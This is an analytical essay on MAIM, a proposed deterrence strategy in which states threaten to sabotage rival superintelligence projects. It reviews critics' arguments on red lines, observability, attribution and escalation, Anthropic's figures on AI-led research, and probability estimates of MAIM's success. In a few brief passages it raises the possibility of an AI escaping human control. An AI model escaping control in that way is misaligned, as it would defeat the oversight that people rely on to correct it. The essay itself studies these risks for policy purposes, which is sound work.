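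Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

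The leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump preferred this name for the whole technology. A government can therefore hold a dialogue on "SI" without believing that anyone is about to build superintelligence in the paper's sense. This makes the dialogue weaker evidence than it appears for the condition that each side takes superintelligence seriously and knows that the other does too. The new name could even make a MAIM threat harder to express, since a warning against building "super intelligence" might now apply to ordinary AI products such as customer service chatbots.

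The other beliefs on the list have even less support. Neither government has publicly said that it would sabotage a project that went too far, and the summit agreements don't define "too far." The rule about military decisions concerns who controls weapons, not who builds superintelligence. Officials may have been blunter in private, and a private warning could deter the other government if its leaders believed it.

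The incident channel is the most useful result for MAIM. If an American training run suddenly failed, Washington could ask Beijing about it before assuming the worst. The channel would make a crude form of MAIM safer, but it wouldn't make either side more confident that the other would act.

### A heavy lift

Mowshowitz thought states could improve the odds of MAIM holding by engineering it deliberately. This would still be difficult, he said, because the rewards for secretly breaking the deal are "immense". He called it "a heavy lift" even if everyone involved supported it, and thought the people in power in Washington in 2025 made it harder.

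Yet Mowshowitz doesn't claim that MAIM can't be done, or even that governments shouldn't try it. He compares the alternative to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to prove that he can't swerve. He says governments that don't want to play that way with superintelligence should have a plan like MAIM in their "back pocket", as ready as possible, and should work out now when they would want to use it.

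## What did other critics add, and how did the authors answer?

Mowshowitz wanted governments to work out in advance when they would use a plan like MAIM. Other critics examined more closely than he did what should trigger an attack and how a rival would know when to attack.

### The comparison with MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They believe AI lacks four of them and doubt that it has the other three.

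| Nuclear deterrence | The AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | Missing: progress is gradual, and no single step resembles a launch |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: developers could hide their datacenters, and a rival may misjudge even an open project |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: an AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Doubtful: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
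| Retaliation almost certainly works | Doubtful: a state can rebuild datacenters or move its training runs |
| The weapons do not launch themselves | Doubtful: an AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards. A state that acts before its rival's project is finished doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. It also isn't necessary to know who the saboteur was, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who is behind it. They add that MAIM only has to last some years.

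Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the arsenal, but attribution still matters because they want early, mild attacks to work as warnings. A developer that doesn't know who ruined its training run can't know whose limit it has crossed or what would make the attacks stop.

Acting early also makes red lines and visibility more important than they are under MAD, because a saboteur has to judge what an unfinished project will become rather than respond to something that has already happened.

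Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees preemption as the plan's main fault. He argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy. Mazarr works at RAND, an American policy research institute. He and two colleagues there had already criticized MAIM about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

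### Where is the red line?

David Abecassis compared MAIM with a checklist based on the general theory of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His seven conditions are that:

- a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line
- its rival can monitor the line
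- its rival can communicate the line clearly
- the rival is able to carry out its threat
- the rival is willing to carry it out
- the threatened cost is greater than the likely gain
- the state's leaders respond to costs and benefits

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its red line, fully automated AI research, which comes so late that a rival would have almost no margin for error. A developer can also reach it by "salami slicing", in steps each too small to justify an attack.

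Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, also has problems. A company that trains a model to be a better programmer will probably make it a better AI researcher too, even if it doesn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they can improve it a great deal after training.

He also finds a circular argument in the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections, instead of relying only on spies. But without inspections, the state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten to attack any large datacenter whose owner refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to see, but then it would have to be willing to destroy datacenters that only run chatbots, the kind Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect. Spying could solve the problem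 less drastically, if it is good enough to support the first threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which is intelligence recursion. They say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If waiting for a recursion turned out to be too late, inspections could support earlier red lines.

They add that a red line doesn't have to be exact, since laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. A state could start with a vague warning and make it clearer through talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed. But they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to be useful.

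Delaney offers a good example of useful vagueness. No published rule specifies exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the risk still restrains Russia. Air defence crews can see the jet on radar, though. American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis discusses, is also vague about how the United States would respond, but an invasion would be obvious. MAIM, by contrast, could be vague about both the response and the event that triggers it.

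### Anthropic's figures

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how hard it would be to choose when to intervene. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 covered the results the same day in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so China did not need spies to learn them.

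Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

By Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, a rival should have waited to act, because Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. A more nervous government could have pointed out that Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. Claude's share of the work is 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on how much autonomy the definition requires.

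The figures so far support Hendrycks and Khoja on speed. The change took months, so a government that was paying attention would have had time to respond. It might have protested at 26% and threatened sabotage at 60%, which is roughly how an escalation ladder should work. But an actual recursion could go much faster than the approach to it, and Anthropic could also stop publishing the number.

Even a company's own red line can be hard to apply. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates risks from advanced AI, examined one of Anthropic's red lines in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, whereas a foreign intelligence agency would usually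 have less information and therefore more reason to assume the worst.

### What can a rival see?

Jason Ross Arnold took up this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published on AI Frontiers, a site that Hendrycks edits. He writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing.

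Arnold thinks states would make both mistakes because they would watch the wrong things. Spies can count chips and datacenters, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Its developers had spent far less than American companies had on their best models.

He also worries about sudden progress. Suppose each government fears that the other is about to break through and will attack any rival that looks close. Each then has a reason to attack first, even if neither has started a recursion.

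Arnold also thinks that American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government that does much more domestic surveillance. If he is right, China could time its sabotage fairly well while the United States would have to guess, so deterrence would not be fully mutual.

Events in November 2026 supported part of Arnold's argument. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models internal. A rival that judged American AI by its public products would have a badly outdated view, and the view would become less accurate if the companies stopped releasing their best models.

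But Mills got the story from more than two dozen people. If a reporter could learn that these models existed, Chinese intelligence presumably could too. Learning how dangerous they were would be much harder, since the recent breakthroughs had shocked even the companies' own researchers.

More access may not settle the matter. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain. Anthropic also made METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

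This weakens the hope that inspections will give clear answers. It is more encouraging for the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose inspectors would report only whether a facility was keeping to agreed limits. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk without the secrets behind them. Anthropic plans to go further and embed outside evaluators in the company. It is unclear whether Beijing would trust an American nonprofit's conclusions.

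Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answered fears of escalation, by blaming the race rather than MAIM. But poor information harms a strategy that depends on attacking at the right time more than one that doesn't plan to attack.

### Does a state lose anything by trying?

Even if both sides could see perfectly well and agreed on the red line, a state might still cross it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme voluntarily as by refusing and suffering sabotage, so it might as well try.

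Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project. Even if it thinks sabotage has a 95% chance of stopping the project, the remaining 5% chance of success is worth five times the cost. The threat of sabotage would deter the government only if it thought sabotage had more than a 99% chance of working.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be nearly so reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. He has also watched tabletop exercises of an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged and slowed each other, but he hadn't yet seen sabotage halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample.

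He concludes that MAIM would have to move from denial to punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening retaliation even if it succeeds. The paper's escalation ladder already includes threats against targets unrelated to AI. Such threats could change a government's calculation, but they are much more likely to start a war.

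Two points support MAIM here. Governments don't always follow expected value, and Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that would probably fail and could start a wider conflict. MAIM also requires less of states than the RAND argument implies. A state that gives up only intelligence recursion keeps its datacenters, chatbots and military AI, some of which it could lose to sabotage, so it would lose much less by holding back than by being attacked. This second point depends on separating recursion from ordinary AI development, which is again the problem of the red line.

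Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing everyone else. Their answer is reasonable if the project really is a bid for dominance, but less convincing if an American company is automating its research to beat another American company. Washington would see an attack on a private business, and Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians who negotiated under such a threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail.

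### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combines many of these doubts in a rough estimate, multiplying three probabilities to put the odds for MAIM at about 25%. His figures also imply how likely MAIM is to fail in different ways.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this, but its attacks do not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
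| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Mowshowitz's doubt that leaders will take superintelligence seriously falls under the 30%. The North Korean case and his question about backups fall under the 28%, where China either doesn't attack or doesn't achieve much. Delaney adds that China has reason to hesitate because the United States apparently could not tell that long-range missiles launched with conventional warheads weren't nuclear.

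The 17% figure is the most alarming because it covers the case where China has done serious damage and the United States carries on anyway. Mowshowitz's fear of escalation applies most strongly to that case.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but his figures put that chance at 42%, because his second premise already includes the delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

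Someone who shared Mowshowitz's doubts might put the chance that China expects to lose its power at 40% instead of 70%, which would lower the result to 14%. Raising either of the 60% figures to 90% instead would give 38%. Even certainty about any one premise would leave the result at 42% or less.

The premises also affect each other. If the chance of backing down were 80%, and this emboldened China enough to raise the chance of effective attacks to 75%, the result would be 42%.

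A commenter under Delaney's essay proposed 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. This total isn't quite comparable to Delaney's, because the 95% is the chance that China tries milder kinds of sabotage, not the chance that it causes a six-month delay. For extreme attacks, the commenter lowered the 95% to 20% and gave a total of 17%, but the product is about 13%.

### Other strategies

Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in datacenters. Chip factories and big datacenters are far easier to watch than the work of AI researchers. But states would have to forgo advanced AI and its benefits, at least for a time. This strengthens the RAND argument about incentives, because a state that complied really would lose its programme.

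Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could keep victory possible by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its datacenters and making its progress hard to follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM.

Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also watch China closely, keep up with it in AI, and disperse and harden its own datacenters. Above all, it would prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr wants AI projects to be hard to attack, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable.

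Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. Laboratory experiments and factories will still take time, even if AIs do the thinking. If he is right, there is little reason to risk a war over any one project. One reason for caution is that, by Anthropic's figures, AI-led research went from almost nothing to a quarter of the company's work in six months. The plan also calls for good intelligence about Chinese AI, which would be harder to get if China hid and dispersed its datacenters too.

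In April 2026, two other RAND researchers published a similar plan, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down.

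Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". They may underrate how much safer a government feels when it knows it can survive a rival's success. But surviving an AI that nobody controls is a different problem. Mazarr's plan includes work on keeping AI under control, but his promise not to attack would apply even to a project that was about to lose control of its AI.
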